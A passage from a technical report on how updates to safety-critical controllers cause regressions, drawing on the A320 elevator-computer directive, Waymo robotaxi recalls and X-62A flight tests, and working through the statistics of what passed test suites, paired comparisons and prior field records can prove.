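On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 pitched down without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed engaged and the aircraft briefly lost some altitude. The Runway Girl Network article *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft* reported that the flight diverted to Tampa and some passengers went to hospital.

On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E for the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The directive required airlines to install version L103+ and prohibited them from installing the affected version, L104 (EASA, 2025). Around 6,000 aircraft needed software or hardware changes, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025), and the deadline was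 the first flight on 30 November. US regulators adopted a similar rule, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

Airbus said its analysis showed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". EASA (2026) said a software update had introduced this susceptibility. In directive 2026-0134, which replaced the emergency directive, EASA still called the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", based on Airbus's preliminary assessment. It also warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

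If Airbus is right, the problem arose when the new software operated with data that radiation had corrupted. These statements don't establish whether Airbus had tested L104 with such data, or why L103+ is less susceptible. An incident with passengers on board exposed the problem. Radiation is a known hazard for aircraft electronics, so the manufacturer was in the best position to foresee the problem, but that does not show that its tests were careless.

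The remedy was largely a return to L103+, which is the older standard, judging by the numbering. This was possible because Airbus still had an approved alternative, whereas Indian Point 3 had failed to keep one.

### Which lessons carry over to learned controllers

Most of the lessons about testing apply regardless of how engineers produced the controller. A neural network runs alongside ordinary software that switches modes, checks the equipment and determines when to hand over control. The latch fault from Turkey Point could therefore occur in that software even if the network worked perfectly. Testers need to send real demands while the system is in each maintenance and test mode, and while it switches between modes.

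Engineers should record a failed controller's internal state and inputs before restarting it, because the restart may make the failure disappear. Without that record, they may replace working parts and then accept a passing test that is little evidence of a repair, as happened at Turkey Point.

The Indian Point mistake could happen as easily with a file of weights as with a program. Developers may test one file and install another, and both will produce plausible commands, so tests after an update should use the copy installed on the machine. A mismatch similar to the one at San Onofre could also occur, because a network given a speed in the wrong units will still produce an output.

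Other lessons depend on logic that people can read. Turkey Point's engineers could work out from diagrams which of the 16 test steps were affected, and the consultants could find a 60-millisecond window that nobody had observed. A trained network has no equivalent diagram. Engineers can replay the recorded inputs to reproduce a failure, but they can't simply tell from the network which other inputs would cause it.

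The repairs also differ, since correcting a latch, unlike retraining a network, changes a known part of the logic. Even so, the latch repair needed enough checking to reveal the breaker fault.

### What a single root-cause report can prove

Turkey Point shows that safety software can pass extensive verification, repeated integrated tests and years of use with a serious fault in it. The evidence for the cause is strong because engineers reproduced the failure on an identical device and could explain each step. The A320 evidence is much weaker, since EASA and Airbus have published only a possible cause. The San Onofre evidence is stronger than the A320 evidence but weaker than that from Turkey Point. The NRC identified a specific error in the calculation, but it also cited manufacturing issues, and a leak after a year of operation is harder to reproduce than a failed pump start.

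A single case, like the event databases, cannot show how often such failures occur. It is also hard to prove that a particular measure would have prevented the failure. The consultants' advice to rely more on analysis is plausible, especially as they then found the spray-pump fault that way, but they already knew where the original fault was when they gave it.

The number of faults a report describes can also depend on when it was written. Turkey Point's report described one fault in November 1994, two in the version the NRC received in February 1995, and three in the July 1995 version. The people who write such reports may have an interest in what they conclude. Florida Power & Light, which was facing a penalty, had a reason to call its error isolated. The consultants found the next error about a month later.

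## Field records of learned controllers after updates

Learned controllers have a much shorter public record than nuclear plants, and much of the useful part comes from driverless taxis in the United States. The leading operator is Waymo, owned by Alphabet. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the report as a recall. Waymo owns its fleet and usually corrects a defect by sending out new software, so a recall does not have to bring cars back to a workshop.

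### The school-bus recall

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it too early. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features that prevent a car from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The fault appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

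| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then passes before the stop arm is back in |
| 25 September | First of 12 police citations that Waymo linked to the fault |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in such events and identify the behaviour |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on a hotfix, a change outside the normal release schedule |
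| 5–17 November | All affected vehicles receive the hotfix in stages |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the report, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo reported no collisions.

By this account the failure was a regression, but it probably also involved a latent fault. The older features seem to have taken precedence over the requirement to stay stopped, which had no visible effect until the predictions changed. The repair fits that explanation, because Waymo changed the order of precedence so that a car stays stopped while the bus displays its signals, and did not report reversing the new prediction method. Something similar happened to the simulated robots in Qin and colleagues' study, where a new reaching network disrupted other, unchanged networks.

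Testers had a sound oracle, because traffic law defines the correct behaviour. But a test that ends once the car has stopped would pass both versions. To expose the fault, a test would have to run until the bus retracts its stop arm and include traffic that makes the waiting car look like an obstruction. The recall report does not list the school-bus tests that the August release passed, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo lacked such a test or ran one that failed to trigger the fault.

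The first known event came about a week after the broad deployment, compared with an average of about four years in Zerger's nuclear reports. Exposure probably explains much of the difference. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, as the company's chief safety officer said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, while a plant's emergency pumps may go years without a real demand. Waymo still took 38 days after the first known event to decide on a hotfix, and another 18 to finish installing it.

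### Whether the changed component was learned

The recall report mentions a changed prediction method but not training or a neural network. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's main publication on how it approves software, doesn't show whether the method was learned either, because its criteria are meant to apply to any technology. Developers often use neural networks for this kind of prediction, so a learned component is plausible but unconfirmed.

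In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks whether Waymo's difficulty in fixing its software is a side effect of a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which developers train the system as a whole instead of building it from separate modules. He gives no evidence that it is. The school-bus case is therefore good evidence about changing one component of a complex driving system, but much weaker evidence about retraining.

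### Whether the repair worked

On 24 November 2025, a week after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, an NHTSA official emailed the company about a complaint from the Austin school district (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The official cited 19 documented cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses and asked whether the company had developed a suitable fix. CBS News reported that by late January 2026 Waymo had received at least two dozen such violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update. A Waymo spokesperson said the company had seen "material improvement".

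On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, a review of whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) describes the agency's filing. NHTSA had identified "a large number" of school bus incidents in its earlier investigation, and a majority happened after 17 November 2025, the day on which Waymo said every affected car had the hotfix. The total is not public. The agency also wants to establish what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found the repair failed.

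Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Both statements can be true. Most of the later incidents may have happened between November and March. Cars may also have passed buses since March without a citation, as happened in the first known event, in September 2025. Schools were also closed for the summer during part of the period.

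Readers also cannot infer the rate of incidents from the word "majority". If NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in the nine weeks before the hotfix was complete and 60 in the 40 school weeks that followed, most incidents would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by about two-thirds. More people were also looking for such incidents by then, which would raise the later count. The majority does show that many cars still passed stopped buses after the repair. Either the hotfix did not fully remove the fault that Waymo had identified, or something else caused the cars to drive on.

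### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At least one later incident seems to have had another cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, and there were no crashes.

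The driving software had stopped the car correctly and then acted on the answer it received. It would pass every test with a simulated assistant who always answered correctly. Engineers would also need to send wrong, late and missing answers, and decide beforehand what the car should do when an answer contradicts its cameras. They would need to test the human assistants too, for example by measuring how often they misjudge a bus on the video they receive. The gap is similar to the one between the two circuit tests at Fermi 2.

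NHTSA had asked about this link more than a month earlier. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA asked how the software or an assistant decides that a car may pass a stopped bus, and how Waymo designs changes to the assistants' interface. Rewording the prompt would count as an update here, even if the driving software stayed the same. But the NTSB's account does not establish that an older version would have handled the bus correctly, so the incident is not known to be a regression.

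### Faults that Waymo has not tied to one release

In two 2026 recalls, unlike in the school-bus case, Waymo did not name a release that introduced the fault. Both reports cover vehicles produced as early as March 2022.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross on 20 April 2026. The car slowed down but did not stop. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. This interim remedy narrowed the operating envelope but did not change the car's response to deep water. When Waymo filed the report in May, it was still working on a final remedy.

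The other recall concerns freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

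The events in Phoenix and the Bay Area look similar, but the cars entered the zones in different ways. A measure that helps a car at a closed ramp may do nothing for one already on the freeway beside a closed lane. When engineers repair a fault, they therefore need to test similar situations as well as the ones in the incident reports.

Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which a reasonable aim overrode a more important one. Testers can look for such conflicts by listing what the car must do and building scenes in which two requirements call for opposite actions. Twenty requirements produce 190 pairs, which is manageable in a simulator, although each pair can conflict in many scenes.

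Comparing releases could not have exposed the flood and construction faults if every version had them. Alternatively, an update that Waymo did not name may have introduced them. The production dates don't show which explanation is correct, because they describe the recalled vehicles and software and may not match when a fault began.

### Further trouble on freeways

The June software did not end the problem. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (L.A. Times, 2026) reported that three cars had entered an active construction zone on Route 101, and that another had reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle holding back traffic on Highway 280. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended its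 freeway service in other states.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Both cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo did not yet have a remedy for it.

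The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the filing. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, and the car rolled forward into a collision. The correct action depended on a signal given several seconds earlier, so a test that presents only the final scene could not reveal the mistake. Waymo finished installing a repair on 6 November.

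Before these November recalls, Koopman had already counted three failed quick fixes, for floods, school buses and construction zones. He argues that in each case Waymo said a repair had handled the problem and kept operating, and further incidents followed. He doubts that the company validates its quick fixes well enough. The seven events that the construction report records after the first measures support him, as do the violations in Austin after the hotfix. The flood report is weaker support because it describes a single event, with restrictions on the same day, and no earlier repair. Koopman also observes that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, though he concedes that this does not prove the stories caused them.

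### How Waymo approves a release

Favarò and colleagues, who work at Waymo, describe twelve criteria that the company uses to judge whether new software is ready. Some concern the development process, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses. Others concern driving, and four of these bear directly on regressions:

- **Collision avoidance.** Engineers simulate conflicts that other road users start and compare the car with a reference model, for instance one of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. They grade the scenarios in groups, and each group has a minimum score.
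- **Predicted collision risk.** They estimate collisions per million miles from real events and from simulations of how past events might have gone. They then compare the new release with earlier ones as well as with human drivers.
- **Impeded progress.** They compare improper stops and delays to other vehicles with target rates.
- **Rules of the road.** They turn traffic laws into testable requirements, set minimum scores for groups of scenarios and estimate how often the car will break a rule.

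A group score can hide negative flips, just as an average can. An accurate collision estimate would not have revealed the school-bus fault, because the fault caused no collisions. The last two criteria can also conflict. A car that hurries out of a bus's way causes less delay but may break the law, and reviewers would see the violation only if the traffic-rule tests included such an encounter.

The owner of each method reports on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides whether to approve it. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the result. No criterion automatically outranks the others, so the board judges all the evidence together, although single events have blocked entire deployments.

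The paper contains no numerical targets, so outsiders can't tell how large a loss in one kind of scenario Waymo would accept in return for gains elsewhere. Waymo (2025) acknowledges in its summary of the paper that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness.

### Staged release

Waymo's approval of a release also covers how it enters service. Favarò and colleagues describe four limits the company can set: the operating conditions, the speed of the rollout across the fleet, the total mileage, and the share of that mileage in each city. During the rollout, staff check whether the cars perform as the review predicted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) described such checks five years earlier.

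A staged release follows the same idea as the Nuclear Energy Agency's advice to modify one set of equipment before the others. It limits the harm a regression can do, but it may not reveal the regression. Suppose a fleet meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week and a fault in the new version affects one encounter in 1,000. If every car had the new version, the fleet would produce about three events a week. If only 5% of the cars had it, engineers would wait nearly seven weeks on average for one event. Statistical analysis is needed to decide how long a period without events must last to support a claim of safety.

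Something like this may have happened in 2025. The August release reached most of the fleet about four weeks after its date, so some cars probably ran it earlier. Waymo's first known event came only after that broad deployment.

Staging also delays repairs. Waymo took 12 days to install the hotfix across the fleet, and at least one car received a citation in that period, on 14 November. The recall report does not specify whether that car already had the new software. A faster rollout would have removed the known fault sooner but increased the risk of a mistake in the hotfix reaching every car at once.

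### Shadow running and rollback

Shadow running can also reduce the risk of an update. The new version receives live sensor data and calculates commands while the old version keeps control, and engineers record where the two disagree. This is a back-to-back test under real conditions that puts nobody at risk from the new version's commands.

The method works well when the new version's first wrong command comes in a situation that the old version also reaches. This was probably true of the school-bus fault. While the old version held the car still, the new one would have commanded it to move, and engineers could have seen the disagreement. The method is poor at revealing errors that build up in the closed loop. If engineers tested the water tank's over-pumping controller this way, the old version would keep the level steady, and the tank would never overflow. Engineers can simulate the effects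 of the new version's commands, but for a car the result then depends on how realistically the simulator models other road users.

Rollback means returning to an earlier approved version, as airlines did when they reinstalled L103+ on their A320s. Waymo's recall report describes no rollback in the school-bus case. Cars continued to use the August software until they received the hotfix, although by Waymo's account the previous release did not have the fault. Waymo may have had good reasons not to roll back. An older version lacks later improvements and may not work with newer maps or components, and rolling back is also an update that needs its own tests. NHTSA asked in its information request whether Waymo could interchange modified components with earlier versions, which bears on whether rollback was possible.

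Rollback does not help if the earlier versions share the fault. Waymo instead dealt with floods and freeways by restricting where and when its cars drive, which can take effect within hours. This works only if the company can predict where the danger will arise. Koopman thinks such restrictions are hard to get right because unforeseen hazards keep appearing.

### The X-62A test aircraft

Military test pilots have flown with learned controllers under much stricter conditions. The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 fighter modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which began with a tournament in which programs from eight companies fought simulated dogfights. Developers later uploaded a learned agent to the aircraft, and the agent flew several sorties against simulated opponents, according to *A survey of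 air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024).

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a series of tests that each team had to complete before a live flight. The teams began with software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the agent flies a simulated aircraft on ordinary computers, and then moved to hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects the simulation to actual aircraft equipment. These tests are a natural place to rerun a regression suite whenever developers change an agent between flights. The test series alone does not show which tests the teams repeated after each change or how many regressions they found.

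*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports later flights, in September 2024, that tested a different kind of protection: a filter that corrects commands before they can take the aircraft past its safety limits. The filter succeeded at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. Because a human pilot was in the loop, these results are evidence about the filter and not about retrained agents.

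The X-62A's flights also covered a narrower range of conditions than a taxi meets on the road. The aircraft had no real-world combat sensors and faced no uncooperative opponents, and its engineers could choose the conditions for each test in advance. A clean record on the X-62A is therefore weak evidence of how a learned controller would perform in conditions that nobody planned.

### What the public records leave out

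Recall reports depend heavily on what the manufacturer chooses to explain. The form has a field for the cause, and Waymo left it empty in the school-bus, flood and construction reports. It explained the school-bus fault under the description of the defect instead. No outside engineer has publicly reproduced that failure, whereas engineers did reproduce the sequencer failure at Turkey Point. Waymo had full access to the software, so its account may well be correct. But it was under investigation when it wrote the report, and it could more easily present a fault confined to one release as solved than a general weakness around school buses.

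Test results are missing too. Waymo wrote that it installed the hotfix after "successful validation" but did not describe the tests or the pass mark. NHTSA had asked for the relevant tests and their results, the exact software version in each incident, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. The recall report omits the software versions and encounter counts, which analysts could use to calculate a failure rate for each release and see whether the hotfix had lowered it.

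The number of known incidents also depends on who is monitoring the vehicles. The Austin bus in the NTSB's case had exterior cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. A city without such cameras may have just as many violations and report far fewer. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its first investigation because of media reports. Waymo found what it later identified as the first event through its own monitoring. A company that monitors its cars closely can therefore have a worse public record than one that does not.

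Overall crash figures can't fill these gaps. The L.A. Times found that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, although its crash rate per million miles was falling. The crash rate could fall despite a serious regression around school buses, because such encounters are a small part of all driving and the known violations caused no crashes. Waymo also argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and its Safety Board considered how often people pass buses illegally before it decided on the recall. That comparison helps in deciding whether the cars should be on the road, but finding a regression requires comparing the new release with the previous one in the same encounters.

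## Why passing tests say little about untested conditions

We can use probability theory to partly work out how much confidence a passed test suite deserves, but the result depends heavily on where the tests come from. Event databases and recall reports can't show how much confidence is justified.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction q of the situations it meets in use, and engineers test it in n situations drawn at random from the same mix. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. If it does, the engineers can rule out any q that would make this chance less than 5%, the usual threshold. The upper limit on q is therefore the value for which (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

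Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) mentions a smaller test at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. Testers put the plant's computer-based protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. If a system passes 5,000 such tests, the 95% upper limit on its probability of failure per demand is 0.0006. If it fails one, engineers normally correct the software and start the count again.

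Engineers can use the same rule to work out how long a staged release must run. In the earlier example, a fleet met 3,000 stopped school buses a week and 5% of its cars had the new version. Engineers would need about 20 weeks without an event in those cars to rule out a fault that affects one encounter in 1,000, compared with one week if the whole fleet had the new version.

Bishop and Povyakalo list the assumptions behind this calculation in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems. The tests must be independent and follow the same distribution as real demands, and testers must have an adequate way to detect any failure. A reactor protection system comes close to meeting these conditions. Staff reset it after each shutdown, so it starts every demand in the same state, and the correct response to each simulated accident is to shut down the reactor. Driving software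 carries information from one moment to the next, and there is rarely such a simple way to tell whether its response was correct.

The limit also applies only to the whole mix of situations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, explains that analysts can apply the rule to a subgroup of patients by using the subgroup's size as n. If only 300 of the 30,000 trials took place in heavy rain, the limit for heavy rain is 1 in 100.

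### When the tests come from other conditions

Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example in which a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of demand. The tests match the expected mix, so the rarest kind, at 0.2% of demands, receives only six. The 95% upper confidence limit on the whole system's probability of failure per demand is about 0.001. When the system moves to a place where the rare kind makes up 10.2% of demands, this limit rises 40-fold to 0.04, although nobody has changed the system or seen it fail. This is because six passes cannot rule out a failure rate of 39% for the rare kind, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%.

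Adding 300 tests of the rare kind would bring the limit back down to about 0.002. Engineers can therefore protect themselves against a change in the mix with little extra testing, provided they know the rare kind exists. If they have never tested a kind of situation, they can't rule out that the controller fails every time it occurs. For example, if the water tank's level sensor is frozen in 1% of the situations the controller meets, the limit stays at 1% or more, however many tests engineers run with a working sensor.

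Passing tests in some conditions doesn't justify assuming that the controller will behave much the same in similar, untested ones. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) rejects that assumption for software because a digital system's output can jump when its input changes slightly. A neural network's output usually changes without jumps, but it can change very steeply, and the ordinary software around the network still switches between modes.

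A regression suite usually isn't a random sample of use, so three divided by the number of tests isn't automatically a 95% upper bound on the failure rate in use, even if every test passes. A deliberately difficult suite can still support a claim about use. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) shows that if testers keep the mix within each kind of demand realistic and only raise the share of the kinds that fail more often, the failure rate in testing is at least as high as in use. But retraining may change which kinds fail more often, so a suite that was hard for the old version may be easy for the new one.

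Reusing the test suite to choose between candidates weakens the evidence further. Suppose developers train 20 versions and release one that passes. If every version has a serious fault that the suite has a 90% chance of catching, and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one version passes and a faulty controller is released.

### How an average hides regressions

Even when the tests are representative, comparing total failures can hide regressions. Suppose engineers run both versions on the same 10,000 scenarios, and the old version fails 100 while the new one fails 80. The new version looks modestly better, but some of its 80 failures may be in scenarios that the old version passed.

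| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes (9,900) | 9,840 | 60 |
| Old version fails (100) | 80 | 20 |

In a hypothetical example, an update repairs 80 scenarios and breaks 60 that previously passed. Guan and Li's driving experiment had worse regressions of this kind, which are called negative flips.

McNemar's test is a standard method for paired results like these. It ignores the 9,860 scenarios in which the versions agree and checks whether the other 140 are split more unevenly than chance would explain. If the update were as likely to break a scenario as to repair one, engineers would expect about 70 of each. The test statistic is (80 − 60)² / (80 + 60) = 2.86, which gives a p-value of about 0.09, so an update with no real effect on the failure rate would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the engineers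 have not shown that the new version is better.

A newer method leads to the same conclusion. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that improve themselves, derives an exact lower limit on the net gain from paired results. That limit is positive only if the lower limit on the share of repairs among the changed results is above one half. Here the observed share is 57%, but its lower limit is about 47% at an overall error level of 5%, so the method does not establish a net gain.

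A statistically significant result would not show that the update is safe, either. If the update had repaired 95 scenarios and broken the same 60, the statistic would be 7.9 and the p-value about 0.005. McNemar's test compares the number of repairs with the number of breakages, so it can't show whether the breakages are acceptable. Engineers can also compare versions sequentially and stop once the result is clear, but this has the same weakness if they compare average success rates.

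The 60 breakages become serious if they all occur in one kind of situation. Suppose the old version passed all 200 scenarios that involve a stopped school bus.

| | Old version's failure rate | New version's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| School buses (200 scenarios) | 0% | 30% |
| Everything else (9,800 scenarios) | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| All scenarios | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Within the school-bus group, McNemar's statistic is 60, so chance is no longer a credible explanation for the difference between the two versions. Which version fails less often overall also depends on how common school buses are. The new version has the lower overall failure rate only when school buses appear in less than about 2.6% of situations. Where they made up 10%, the new version would fail 3.2% of the time and the old version 0.9%.

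Engineers can find such a cluster only if they have labelled the scenarios by kind, and searching many labels produces false alarms. With 100 groups and a 5% threshold, about five groups would look worse by chance. The test can also miss real faults in small clusters. If the update broke three school-bus scenarios and repaired none, an exact version of the test would give a p-value of 0.25, yet each of the three could be a real fault. When the simulator gives the same result every time, a change from pass to fail is certainly real, and an engineer can inspect it without statistics.

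### Why recordings of the old version fall short

A company with a large fleet can feed its many hours of recorded sensor data to the new version and count how often its actions differ from the old version's. Suppose they differ in only 0.1% of steps and a run has 1,000 steps. If the differences are independent, the chance that a run contains at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. After the first different action, the recording still shows what the old version observed. The new version might have observed something else, so the rest of the recording is no longer a reliable test of it.

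The figure is high because it assumes the differences occur independently. If they came in bursts of ten consecutive steps, only about 10% of runs would contain one. Many changed actions are also harmless because the feedback loop corrects them. If the new controller runs the tank's pump slightly too fast for one second, the level will rise slightly and the controller can then slow the pump. But an update that leaves most actions unchanged can still alter the course of many runs, as happened when Li and colleagues changed only the entry rules of their robots' skills.

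Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed how far errors can build up in controllers trained by imitation. Let ε be the controller's average chance of an error per step in the situations that the expert visits, and let T be the number of steps in a run. In the worst case, the first error takes the controller into a situation that its training data did not cover, where it makes another error, and so on until the run ends. The chance of a first error during the run is at most εT, and that error can lead to at most T bad steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most εT².

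The square of T is the important part. The table assumes that ε is 0.001 at every step and that the controller never recovers.

| Steps in a run | Expected errors on the expert's own runs | Expected errors in the closed loop, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

The same reasoning applies to an update if we treat the old version as the expert and count any departure from its behaviour as an error. A disagreement rate measured on recordings may then greatly understate how differently the new version will behave once it is in control. Real controllers often do better than the worst case. If this one always returned to familiar situations within ten steps, a run of 1,000 steps would contain, on average, at most about ten bad steps.

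To test the new version, engineers have to run it in a simulator or on the real machine. Real trials are expensive. According to *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), robotics researchers who lack an accurate simulator commonly judge an imitation-trained controller on fewer than 50 runs. Even if all 50 runs succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 6%.

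### The case for starting the count again

If an update invalidates all earlier evidence, engineers need another 30,000 failure-free trials after each update to keep a failure limit of 1 in 10,000. IEC 61508 comes close to requiring this. Salako and colleagues explain that the standard accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions.

The main reason for such strictness, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much less reliable that fault may make the system. Most models of how software improves through debugging instead assume that each repair works, or at least that failed repairs average out. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

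Their data also show why a long history of repairs offers less assurance than it seems to. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units of running time to 74,364, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054. This is because faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, and those that remain cause failures rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

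Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish the reliability required of the most demanding systems. If an aircraft computer is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure must be about ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

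Butler and Finelli also tested whether data from earlier versions could reduce the testing time needed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued perfectly, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolating from a series of improving versions therefore can't replace testing for failure rates below one in ten million hours. Their argument is limited to that range, so it does not rule out testing for a more modest claim, such as 1 failure in 10,000 trials.

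### The case for partial credit

Salako and colleagues accept that a small change can ruin a system's reliability, but they regard this as rare and think it wasteful to discard the old record. They use conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor specifies a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate and updates it with the test results. Assessors seldom have evidence for a complete distribution, so the conservative method requires only a few beliefs that they can defend. The result is the lowest confidence given by any distribution that fits those beliefs.

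Their vehicle example concerns an unchanged car in a new city, but the formula also covers a new version in the same environment. The target is 95% confidence that the new version causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. The calculation assumes the following:

- Each mile is an independent trial with a constant risk, and neither version has had a fatal event.
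- Before any driving, the assessor is 90% confident that each version meets a much stricter engineering goal of one fatal event per 10 billion miles.
- The assessor is 95% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one.
- Because hardware can fail, neither version can be safer than one event per 10¹⁵ miles.

A version judged alone would need 75.5 million clean miles. The 3/n rule would demand 300 million, and the difference comes from the assessor's initial 90% belief. With an old version in the picture, the lowest possible confidence is

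0.85a / (0.85a + 0.05b + 0.05c),

where a, b and c are the probabilities of seeing both clean records in three different cases. In case a, both versions exactly meet the engineering goal. In case b, the old version is almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. In case c, both just miss it. After 460 million clean miles with the old version and 17 million with the new one, a is 0.95, b is 0.84 and c is 0.008, which gives a confidence of 95%. The old record has saved about 58 million miles of testing.

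Other old records give these results in the same formula:

| Clean miles with the old version | Clean miles needed with the new version |
|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

In the last row, an excellent old record makes the new version harder to approve than no record at all. This looks absurd, but it follows from case b. A long clean record makes c negligible, but an almost perfect old version would produce a clean record of any length, so b does not shrink. By 10 billion miles, we would expect even a version that exactly meets the engineering goal to have had one fatal event, so a begins to shrink too. None of the stated beliefs rules out the idea that a superb old version implies an inadequate new one, so a cautious calculation has to allow for it, although Salako and colleagues expect readers to object.

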